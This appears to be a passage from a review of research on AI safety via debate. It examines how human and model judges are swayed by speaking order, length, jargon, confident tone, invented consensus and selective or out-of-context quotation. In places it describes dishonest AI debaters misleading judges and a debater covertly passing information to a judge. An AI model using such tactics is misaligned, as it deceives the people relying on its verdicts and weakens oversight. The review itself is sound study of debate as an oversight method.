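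Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) report a persistent advantage for the second speaker in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four models debated 145 moral and opinion questions before a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In five of the six pairings of debaters, all except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates. The questions had no correct answers, so the results show that the judge favored the second speaker but can't show that this made it less accurate.

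The second speaker's advantage may come partly from the position it defended. The first speaker chose a position, and the second had to take the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of a judge likely to disagree with its own beliefs, and it often changed sides to suit that judge. But the real judge didn't have the personality described. On a given question, it favoured the same position in 86% of its verdicts on average, whoever was debating.

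If the real judge's opinions resembled the debaters' own, many first speakers will have given their opponents the position that the judge preferred. Carro and colleagues had each pair debate every question twice, with a different model opening each time, which cancels out differences in the models' skill. But when both models chose the same position as opener, that position came first in both debates. If it was the weaker position, speaking first would still look like a disadvantage.

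Human judges in one experiment seemed to favour the first speaker instead. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Most of the debates had a persuasive technique added to one side. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates with no added technique, those figures were 75% and 32%, and 71% of judges chose the first speaker.

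The honest debater always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, an order the researchers describe as balanced. Comparing the two speaking orders therefore also means comparing two different pairs of stories. The researchers treated the 369 verdicts as independent and calculated that chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. The evidence is much weaker than that because there were only four stories. If order made no difference and the researchers had assigned it to the stories at random, the honest debater would still have spoken first in both of the easiest stories one time in six.

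Other results from the same paper help show whether the stories differed in difficulty. Visitors to a mystery website had read the original stories and voted on each suspect. Six language models also judged the four debates without added techniques. The readers' column in the table counts only guilty votes against the two suspects in the debate, one guilty and one innocent, and gives the culprit's share of those votes. The last column covers the 242 human judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

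| Story | Honest debater spoke | Readers' votes for the culprit | Model judges right | Human judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

The readers and the models did no better on the first two stories, which suggests that those stories were not simply easier. Readers found one story in each pair easy and the other hard. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the honest debater spoke first and in 8 of 12 when the honest debater spoke second. In the leprechaun story, readers overwhelmingly suspected the culprit, but only about half of the human judges chose him when his accuser spoke second.

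This makes a real advantage for the first speaker more likely than the four stories alone would suggest, but doesn't prove it. The human judges saw only the debates, and a debate can make an easy story misleading by stressing the wrong clues. The models may also have been biased toward the second speaker, since they chose the first in only 9 of their 24 verdicts. That bias would have lowered their scores on the first two stories and hidden that these stories were easier.

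The experiments on speaking order don't support a general rule about who benefits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the side that spoke last, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may have too. The people judging detective stories probably favoured the side that spoke first. Khan and colleagues' human judges showed little position bias, but their debates were simultaneous, so neither side spoke last.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues could have tested the effect of speaking order directly. The debaters wrote their main arguments without answering each other, and rebutted a fixed outline of the opposing case, not the opponent's actual words. Either side's speeches could therefore have come first with little rewriting. Showing some judges each story's debate in one order and other judges the same debate in reverse would have separated the effect of speaking first from the difficulty of the story.

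## Do length, confidence and technical language win verdicts?

A count of wins can't show whether style swayed a judge, because longer arguments often contain more evidence and debaters may sound surer when they have the better case. To isolate style, an experimenter has to change how an argument is written without changing its content, for both the honest and the dishonest debater. In the most direct attempt with human judges, the detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues added persuasive tactics to one side of a debate. Verdicts moved about nine percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

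### Four tactics in detective-story debates

In each debate, one side accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Each side describes the case, argues that its suspect is guilty and gives a rebuttal. Language models wrote a plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four tactics and left the rest of the debate unchanged. The researchers made two versions for each combination of story, tactic and side, which gave 64 rewritten debates and 68 in total.

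Each judge read one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by choosing the side that accused the culprit. Of the 369 judges, 72 read a plain debate. The table shows how the other 297 were divided and how much each tactic changed their verdicts.

| Tactic | What the debater did | Judges | Shift towards that debater, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Treated one early reason as the starting point and kept returning to it | 74 | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
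| Fallacies | Relied on bad reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim | 76 | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 75 | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Extra length | Added a second reason with its own supporting facts | 72 | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| All four together | | 297 | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

In the researchers' example, jargon turns a witness's small mistake about the time into "a localized temporal inconsistency". This adds no evidence but makes the argument sound more expert.

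All four estimates favour the side using the tactic, but none is statistically significant alone. With about 75 judges per tactic, the experiment could have missed an effect of this size. The results also give no reason to think that one tactic works better than another, because differences as large as those in the table would appear in most repetitions even if all four worked equally well. They are therefore evidence that the tactics work as a group, but they don't establish that any one of them, such as jargon, wins verdicts.

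### How the researchers calculated the shift

In every debate, Side A spoke first and Side B second. The analysis uses a signed predictor, *X*, to record which side used a tactic. *X* is +1 if Side A used it, −1 if Side B did, and 0 in a plain debate. The researchers then fitted this model:

log-odds that the judge chooses Side A = *α* + *βX*

Here *α* is the judges' general leaning towards Side A, and *β* is the effect of a tactic. A positive *β* means that judges moved towards whichever side used the tactic. The sign of *X* lets the researchers combine debates in which different sides used the tactic, without the effects cancelling out.

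Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted the result into a change in probability:

Δ = ½ [*σ*(*α* + *β*) − *σ*(*α* − *β*)]

The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns log-odds into a probability. With the estimates *α* = 0.448 and *β* = 0.366, a judge had a 69% chance of choosing Side A when Side A used the tactic and a 52% chance when Side B did. Half of this gap of about 17 points is the reported 8.6, which is roughly what a debater gains by using a tactic when the opponent uses none.

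The formula does not depend on which side was right. Accuracy was 52% in debates with tactics and 51% in debates without them, because the tactics helped the honest side as often as the dishonest one. The published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the honest debater used a tactic and 43% when the dishonest debater did. The tactics would lower accuracy if dishonest debaters used them more often.

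The model also assumes that a tactic helps either speaker equally (on the log-odds scale), and the raw choices cast some doubt on this. Judges chose Side A, which spoke first, in 71% of plain debates, 67% of debates in which Side A used a tactic, and 50% of debates in which Side B did. Compared with the plain debates, a tactic seems to have helped Side B a lot and Side A not at all. Side A may have had less to gain because judges already favoured it. But with only 72 judges, the 71% could be off by about ten points in either direction, so the difference may also be due to chance.

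### Did judges notice the tactics?

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias, defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. Among those who had read a debate in which one side used a tactic, 55% reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate. Only 30% correctly identified the side using the tactic, and 11% also recognised which tactic it was. Judges recognised extra length most often, at 21%, compared with about 8% for each of the other tactics.

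The 88 judges who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a tactic may lead judges to discount the argument. But judges answered the questions after giving their verdicts, so rejecting a side may instead have made them more willing to call it biased.

The published counts fit this second explanation better. Another 76 judges reported bias but did not attribute it to the side using the tactic, and 80% of them had voted for that side. Judges who noticed no bias chose the side using the tactic 53% of the time, compared with 63% for all judges who reported bias. That difference could be due to chance, but if noticing bias protected judges, those who noticed none should have been the easiest to sway. The researchers asked about bias only afterwards so that judges would not go looking for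 it, so we can't tell whether judges noticed bias before or after they chose a side.

Judges who correctly identified which side was using the tactic weren't more accurate either. They were right 52% of the time, against 51% for the others. Half of the tactics were on the honest side, and a judge who distrusts jargon will reject a sound argument written in it as readily as a false one. Judges who said they were familiar with the tactic in their debate were just as likely as other judges to choose the side using it.

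Judges rarely mentioned the tactics when explaining their verdicts. Of the 194 written explanations analysed from debates with a tactic, 13 referred to a bias, 19 referred to some other flaw in the reasoning, and 162 mentioned neither.

### Length or a second reason?

One of these explanations shows why the result for extra length is hard to interpret. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a guest steals a necklace at a party, and a retired colonel in a baggy suit is wrongly suspected. A judge chose the side accusing the colonel because the colonel's large pockets gave him somewhere to hide the necklace. That side had used the extra-length tactic, but the pockets were also second on the researchers' list of reasons to suspect him. The judge may therefore have been responding to what the extra sentences said rather than to the length itself.

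Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer argument regardless of its quality. In this experiment, the longer argument also had more evidence, so a judge without verbosity bias might still have preferred it. The judge was wrong about the colonel, but giving weight to an extra relevant fact is not in itself a mistake.

### Why the effect may differ in other debates

Six language models first judged each debate. The researchers kept a debate with a tactic only if at least one model moved towards the side using it and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated it again. In the plain version of *The Diamond Necklace*, two of the six models chose the side accusing Fiona. That number rose to four and five in the two versions with a longer case against her, and fell to one and zero in the two with a longer case against the colonel.

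The 8.6 points therefore come from tactics selected for their effect on models, and jargon or padding chosen without testing would probably have less effect. The selection is still relevant to AI debate, because training debaters to win verdicts would also favour tactics that work on the judge. But the researchers told the models which tactics to use, so the experiment can't show whether training would produce them.

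The experiment also used only four stories. Each appeared with tactics on both sides, so differences in difficulty between stories can't explain the shift, though they could explain the result on speaking order. Other stories could still give a larger or smaller shift, and the statistical interval doesn't account for that. The researchers excluded 29 people for reading too fast, under a rule that was not in their registered plan.

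A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain debate, so an honest debater could not point out that the other side had distorted its claim or hidden a weak point behind technical terms. The original argument for debate depends on the opponent being able to expose such tricks. The experiment shows that judges can be swayed when the opponent answers the accusation but ignores how the other side presents it. It is still unknown whether a direct reply would remove the effect.

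### Longer arguments before model judges

Khan and colleagues came across verbosity bias while trying to improve their debaters. When a debater revised its argument after criticism, the new version won more often but was also much longer, so they couldn't tell whether it won because it was better or just longer. To measure the effect of length, they held a tournament on 291 QuALITY questions. The six debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo.

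Debaters with higher word limits earned higher Elo ratings, a measure of success borrowed from chess. Khan and colleagues concluded that their model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were of lower quality. The tournament can't fully separate the effect of length from that of content, since a debater with 300 words has room for more quotations. For later debates, they asked debaters for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. This stopped debaters from gaining much through length, but it did not change the judges' preference for longer arguments.

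*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content more carefully, although its judges compared finished answers instead of debates. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new factual content, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better.

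The five judges were released in 2024 and 2025, after the model that judged Khan and colleagues' tournament. The middle column below is the share of padded pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Net preference for the padded answer | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | Helped |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | Helped |
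| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | Helped |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | Almost none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | Hurt slightly |

All five judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one in at least 88% of pairs, so even those that rewarded padding could recognise useful content. Claude's preference for the unpadded answer is weaker evidence than the preferences for padding, because its 12-point margin is a net difference of only six pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, wrote the padding, and judges might respond differently to padding written by a person.

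A debater that learned to pad its speeches for one of these judges might gain nothing by padding them for another. Experimenters therefore have to test the judge they use. Soumik found no prompting method that reduced verbosity bias in every judge, so limiting speech length is still a more dependable safeguard than prompting.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges preferred Markdown by a net 40 to 76 points, while GPT-4o preferred it by 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If one debater uses bullet points and the other writes paragraphs, a model judge may favour the first for that reason alone.

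### Confident wording

Confidence in a debate can mean a debater's tone, or what researchers measure from the probabilities a model assigned to the words it wrote. The judge can see whether a debater hedges or writes "there is no doubt", but doesn't normally see the probabilities. A model can write "I am certain" whether those probabilities are high or low.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test of tone alone. The researchers added either a confident phrase, such as "very confidently", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure", to the same answers, without changing whether they were correct. In one task, model judges marked answers to factual questions as right or wrong, with a reference answer to check against. The table gives the results for two Llama models judging answers written by GPT-4.

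| Judge and type of answer | No phrase added | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: accepted correct answers | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B: rejected wrong answers | 47% | 62% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B: accepted correct answers | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama-3-70B: rejected wrong answers | 68% | 74% | 76% |

The smaller judge rejected about half of the correct answers when they included a hedge, even though it had a reference answer to compare them with. Hedging also made it more likely to reject wrong answers. The larger judge was much less sensitive to hedging. Neither judge rewarded confident phrases, and both accepted plain answers most often.

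If the same is true in debates, a dishonest debater gains more by leaving out its doubts than by insisting that it is certain. An honest debater who admits that the evidence is incomplete could lose to an opponent who expresses no doubt. The experiment did not test this, since no debater could attack or defend a hedge. The judges were also old models, and the effect was smaller in larger models.

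Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a setup closer to a debate. One copy of a model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral language. A second copy argued for a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. A third chose between them and rated its own confidence. For example, one question asked for the full name of a Spanish football club that plays in white and black and whose name starts with "Real". The neutral side answered Real Unión, and the persuasive side insisted on "the legendary club, Real Madrid!!" The five models tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

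The main measure gives more weight to mistakes that the judge makes confidently. It is the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts divided by its total confidence in all its verdicts. If a judge gets one of four questions wrong, and its confidence is 0.8 on that question and 0.4 on each of the others, the ordinary error rate is 25% but the weighted rate is 0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 40%. Agarwal and Khanna calculated confidence by multiplying the judge's own rating by a score based on its word probabilities.

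The researchers found that even small models could argue for false answers well enough to mislead copies of themselves, often with high confidence. They also varied the word limit for both answers from 30 to 300. Most models made the fewest confident mistakes at 90 to 120 words. Above that, some got worse and others stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that very short answers left out necessary detail and that long ones gave the emotional side more room to persuade. Because both answers had the same limit, this result reflects the length of the whole exchange, not a preference for the longer answer.

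These results don't show that tone caused the mistakes. The emotional style was always on the wrong side, and no judge saw the two answers written in the same tone. A judge that chose Real Madrid may have been swayed by the exclamation marks or may have believed that Real Madrid was the answer. A proper test would also have included neutral arguments for wrong answers and emotional arguments for correct ones. There was also no rebuttal, so the honest side couldn't point out that Real Madrid's colours don't match the question.

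### Claims of authority and agreement

A debater can also sound convincing by claiming that experts agree with it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, describes how nine models responded to such claims after giving a verdict. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their 14 tasks included deciding whether text was toxic or written by AI. The researchers challenged each verdict in several ways:

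| Challenge | Verdicts changed, averaged over the 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 22% |
| A counterargument | 19% |
| A claim of expert authority | 22% |
| An invented consensus of reviewers | 44% |

The averages come from the paper's results for each task. Claiming expert authority worked no better than expressing mild doubt. Inventing a consensus of reviewers worked twice as well as either, although the judge had no evidence that they existed. For comparison, repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model.

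Most of the changed verdicts went from right to wrong. This is partly because, by design, every challenge opposed the judge's first verdict. If first verdicts are usually right, even random changes will mostly introduce errors. In a debate, the side under attack could also point out that the consensus was invented. The experiment shows that current models can give weight to unsupported claims, but not how often such claims would win a debate.

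### Does a debater's measured confidence help?

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's word probabilities reveal when its reasoning is weak. If they do, a judge could use them to look past the model's tone. In the paper's debates about how to grade student essays, one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores and another criticised its reasoning. GPT-5-mini rated how well each had reasoned.

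Higher measured confidence was weakly correlated with better ratings. The correlation averaged 0.335 for the debater proposing a score and 0.177 for the critic, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest correlation for each rating.

Measured confidence was better at flagging severe failures, such as invented evidence. Given one response with a severe failure and one without, it would identify the failed one about 80% of the time for the proposer and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% by guessing. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic has more possible things to say, so its wording is less predictable even when its reasoning is good. This would make the signal less useful for the critic, whose job is to find mistakes.

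The experiment covers one task and one family of models, and another model supplied the quality ratings. It doesn't test whether confident debaters were right or whether they won, so it isn't evidence that a confident tone persuades judges.

In a 2025 experiment on moral and opinion questions, Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they agreed with. The models may have expressed those positions more confidently or had better arguments for them.

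### How little is known about people

There is much less evidence on how a confident tone affects human judges. The paper on hedging reports that people, unlike models, based their verdicts on whether the answers were correct. They were checking single answers or choosing between two, with no debaters trying to persuade them.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. As in consultancy, nobody argued against the adviser. When people got no feedback on whether their final answers were right, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. Flattery was the strategy most associated with persuasion.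 The researchers did not assign advisers to flatter or not, so some other feature of those conversations may explain the association.

Confidence can also make people less willing to accept a verdict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people decided whether written statements were truthful after seeing a slider that showed a made-up AI verdict and its confidence. They wrongly rejected confident accusations of lying. Confidence shown on a slider differs from a confident tone of voice, but the result is a reason not to assume that more confidence always persuades people.

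Human debates provide only indirect evidence. Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric, style or superficial behaviour for only a few of the wrong verdicts in their study, but they may have missed some cases, because a reader can recognise the influence of style only if the judge's comments reveal it. In the detective-story experiment, most judges' explanations mentioned neither bias nor faulty reasoning.

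## Does quoted evidence help judges or mislead them?

Of the 16 human judges in the QuALITY experiments who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 13 (81%) said they decided mostly on quotations. This is usually sensible, because in experiments that separated quotations from the surrounding arguments, quotations made judges more accurate, while arguments often added nothing. But debaters choose what to quote, and a genuine quotation can support a wrong answer.

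### What a verified quotation guarantees

In Khan and colleagues' system, the debater marks where each quotation begins and ends. A program then searches the story for the same sequence of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees the quotation highlighted in green as verified if the program finds a match, and in yellow as unverified if it doesn't. The program doesn't check passages that the debater hasn't marked. Michael and colleagues' software also lists the quotations in the order they appear in the story, which helps the judge work out how they fit together.

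The check catches invented and reworded text, but it doesn't detect quotes taken out of context. From the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain had sold the maps", a debater could quote "the captain had sold the maps" and receive a verified label. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could also present a character's question as a statement and still receive a verified label. An honest debater who copies one word wrongly, however, gets the same unverified label as one who invents a whole sentence.

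An invented example shows how an opponent can correct a misleading quotation. Suppose another question about Orla, the engineer who switches off her colony's beacon, asks whether the captain agreed to it. The story reads:

> "Do it," said the captain. Then he saw which switch she was reaching for and shouted at her to stop.

The correct answer is that he did not agree. The dishonest debater quotes only the first sentence, which the program verifies, and a judge who sees nothing else should lean towards the wrong answer. The honest debater then quotes the second sentence, and the judge can see that the captain had misunderstood what Orla meant to do. If the dishonest debater had no opponent, or the opponent overlooked that sentence, the judge would not know it existed.

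Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. *JANUS* (2026) draws on research showing that the choice, framing and order of true statements can all change how people interpret them. Language models have a similar weakness. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes models that combine accurate fragments into conclusions the evidence does not support.

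### Do arguments add anything to the quotations?

In the earliest QuALITY debate experiments, quotations helped people answer questions, but arguments did not. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers read each story and argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters. They supported each argument with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters. Neither writer saw the other's argument.

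The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. Unlike the judges in the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, they could look at the whole story, and clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the text. Each judge answered some questions with only the story, others with the story and the excerpts, and others with the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the wrong option had tempted earlier readers who were in a hurry, readers who had read the whole story, or both. Judges' accuracy followed the same pattern in each group:

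| Wrong option had tempted | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of reader | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the whole story only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Some judges may have barely read the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds with excerpts alone and 57 seconds with both excerpts and arguments, but two full-length arguments would take much longer than three seconds to read. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Judges who said they read the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

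The researchers suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side could point out flaws in the other's case. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers added a counter-argument to each original argument and could include further excerpts. The judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 people in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain if unsure. In a comparison condition, they saw the excerpts without arguments.

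When the bonus scheme made it worthwhile to answer at 60% confidence, judges who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, both before and after the second set of excerpts. Judges who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Excluding abstentions, final accuracy was 81% without arguments and 78% with them. Under a second bonus scheme, which rewarded answering only above 75% confidence, judges gave a wrong final answer 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them. None of these differences was statistically significant.

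These null results concern only what arguments add to quotations, and they don't show that debate is useless when the judge can't read the source. In the single-turn experiment, judges who saw both arguments and quotations were more accurate than judges who saw only the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges could also search the story, which left the debaters less to contribute. Because the writers prepared everything in advance, judges couldn't ask questions or extend an unfinished exchange.

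Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of itself without seeing the story. The debaters wrote only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily, and it was much more accurate with quotations alone. The three conditions ranked the same way in consultancy. Khan and colleagues concluded that free-form argument helps whoever is defending the wrong answer, presumably because it lets them explain what a quotation supposedly means.

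The researchers still kept both arguments and quotations in their main experiments because people find a debate with arguments more natural to read. The comparison doesn't show that human judges would also do best with quotations alone. A person who hasn't read the story may need someone to explain who is speaking and why a line matters.

### Why more quotation did not mean better verdicts

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges saw less quoted text in debates than in consultancies but were right more often. Human debaters revealed about 3.5% of the story on average, and human advisers in consultancy revealed about 5.8%. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

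Consultancies contained more quotation than debates partly because they were longer, averaging 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7. Judges who are unsure ask for another round, so some of the extra text resulted from their doubts rather than causing them. But advisers also quoted more in each round. They quoted 402 new characters of the 500 allowed, while the two debaters together quoted 362.

Michael and colleagues suggest that advisers needed more evidence because judges had little reason to trust what they wrote without it. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it, even without a quotation. The opponent can also quote lines that the other debater leaves out. Without an opponent, an adviser defending a wrong answer can fill every speech with genuine quotations and omit the one that would settle the question.

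Selective quotation was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in consultancy. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of them to the judge failing to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser, and Khan and colleagues attributed 74% to the same cause. Judges often asked for evidence against the adviser's answer. If the adviser produced none, judges couldn't tell whether none existed or the adviser was hiding it.

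### Quotations that fail the check

A verified label helps only if the judge uses it. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions to trust only verified ones. To test this, they took finished debates on 150 questions and either removed the labels from one side's quotations or changed them from verified to unverified, without altering the words. Under the original instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side's labels they changed.

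The researchers then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. With these instructions, the judge was highly accurate when the dishonest debater's quotations were labelled unverified, but inaccurate when the honest debater's were. The honest debater's quotations were still genuine, so the new instructions had made the judge follow the label even when it was wrong. A judge who can't see the story is still better off following the labels, but an honest debater can then lose by copying quotations carelessly.

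This didn't seem to happen in the debates with human judges. Khan and colleagues didn't blame any of those wrong verdicts on the honest debater's unverified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo, which argued in those debates, mostly quoted verified text, while weaker debaters invented quotations more often.

More recent models can still be misled by invented evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested seven models on false claims supported by fabricated evidence, such as expert statements and leaked reports. The models' belief in the claims rose by 93% on average. They were not judging debates, so the result doesn't show whether an opposing debater or a verification label would have protected them.

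### Is it a mistake to rely on quotations?

Verified quotations are the only part of a QuALITY debate that the judge knows to be accurate, so it makes sense for the judge to trust them more than a debater's unsupported word. Judges go wrong when they assume that a genuine quotation makes the debater's interpretation of it right. In one question from the two-turn experiment, the judge had to identify the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters.

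Both sides quoted the ship's machine saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The side defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation was genuine but fitted both answers equally well. The other side then quoted the machine's explanation that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you", which gave the judge a reason to doubt the bounty-hunter answer.

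A quotation should move a judge less when the other side could easily have found one just as good. Suppose an honest debater can find a line that seems to support the correct answer in 95% of stories, and a dishonest debater can find one for the wrong answer in 80%. A judge who gives each answer a 50% chance and then sees a quotation supporting one of them should raise that answer's probability only to about 54%, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

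The judge can learn much more from the opponent's reply. Suppose an opponent can produce a contradicting quotation for 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If the opponent produces none, a claim that started at 50% should rise to 82%, since 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.20) ≈ 0.82. If the opponent can find a contradicting quotation for only 30% of false claims, the probability should rise to just 56%. How far a judge can rely on an unanswered quotation therefore depends on how good the opponent is at finding evidence, and honest debaters in both QuALITY experiments often missed the best line.

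Judges can also be too certain when there is good evidence on both sides. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 claims labelled in a fact-checking dataset as having conflicting evidence. The models declared the claim supported or refuted in 21% to 48% of cases, although they had been told to report such conflicts and given three examples. When asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

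This experiment had no debaters, and Xu had not independently confirmed the dataset's labels. In a debate, the equivalent mistake would be reporting near-certainty after both sides had produced strong quotations. A judge who must choose one of two answers can still express doubt by reporting a probability near 50%.

The detective-story experiment offers some evidence that human judges do better when they focus on concrete evidence. Liu and colleagues found that, among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity.

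This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign judges to look at one kind of evidence. More careful judges may have been more likely both to notice physical clues and to be right. The easier stories may also have contained more physical evidence, in which case judges who cited it would have been right more often even if it had not helped them.

Judges also gave their explanations after the verdict, and only if they chose to. If the physical clues in a story point to the culprit, a judge who chose the culprit can easily cite them, whatever prompted the choice. To test whether physical evidence helps, researchers could ask a random half of the judges to examine it before deciding. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether prompts to check the evidence improve accuracy.

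Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may come away with a biased view of the evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can use small inaccuracies, within the margin the rules allow, to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter without hurting its chances of winning. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This result is about what else the judge might come to believe, so it doesn't explain wrong verdicts.

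### When there is nothing to quote

Relying on quotations works badly when the correct answer depends on something being absent from the source. In the alien-ship debate, the best argument against the wrong answer was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can prove. A judge who trusted only quotations might favour the wrong answer because it came with a genuine line from the story. The judge would do better to ask the side defending that answer for a line that mentions bounty hunters. If that side can't provide one, this supports the other side, since the defenders had every reason to quote such a line.

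More quotations may not settle a question of interpretation, because the two sides disagree about what the text means, not what it contains. Parrish and colleagues read all the arguments for four stories and found that the writers' strategies depended on the type of question. When one answer was plainly false, writers defending the correct answer relied on key passages, while their opponents sometimes lied or took facts out of context. When the question was about something like a story's mood, both answers could often be defended fairly, and one was just better or more complete.

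Many real disputes have no agreed source text. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story and the judge would have no way to find out. They suggest that debaters in other fields could use different kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. But a model may know things from its training that it can't trace to any source. And on a logic problem where the judge can already read every fact, checking quotations doesn't help the judge decide whether the conclusion follows.

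## Can debate correct a judge who starts with a false belief?

The QuALITY experiments can't answer this question. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, for example, judges nearly always started close to even odds, so they had no firm beliefs for a debate to correct. But people often already have an opinion on questions about the real world.

In two experiments, people gave their answers before and after debates about factual claims. People who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 45% of debates in the first experiment and 35% in the second. An unopposed adviser corrected about the same share of wrong answers, but talked many more people out of right ones.

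A judge can reason well and still keep a false belief. Suppose the arguments in a debate are nine times as likely to come up if answer A is correct as if answer B is correct. A judge who began with even odds should finish 90% sure of A, while one who began 90% sure of B should finish at even odds, even though both weighed the arguments in the same way. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, would also lead the second judge to underestimate the arguments for A. Both experiments measured how often judges still held false beliefs after a debate, but neither measurement can distinguish confirmation bias from a reasonable reluctance to change sides.

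### Claims about COVID-19

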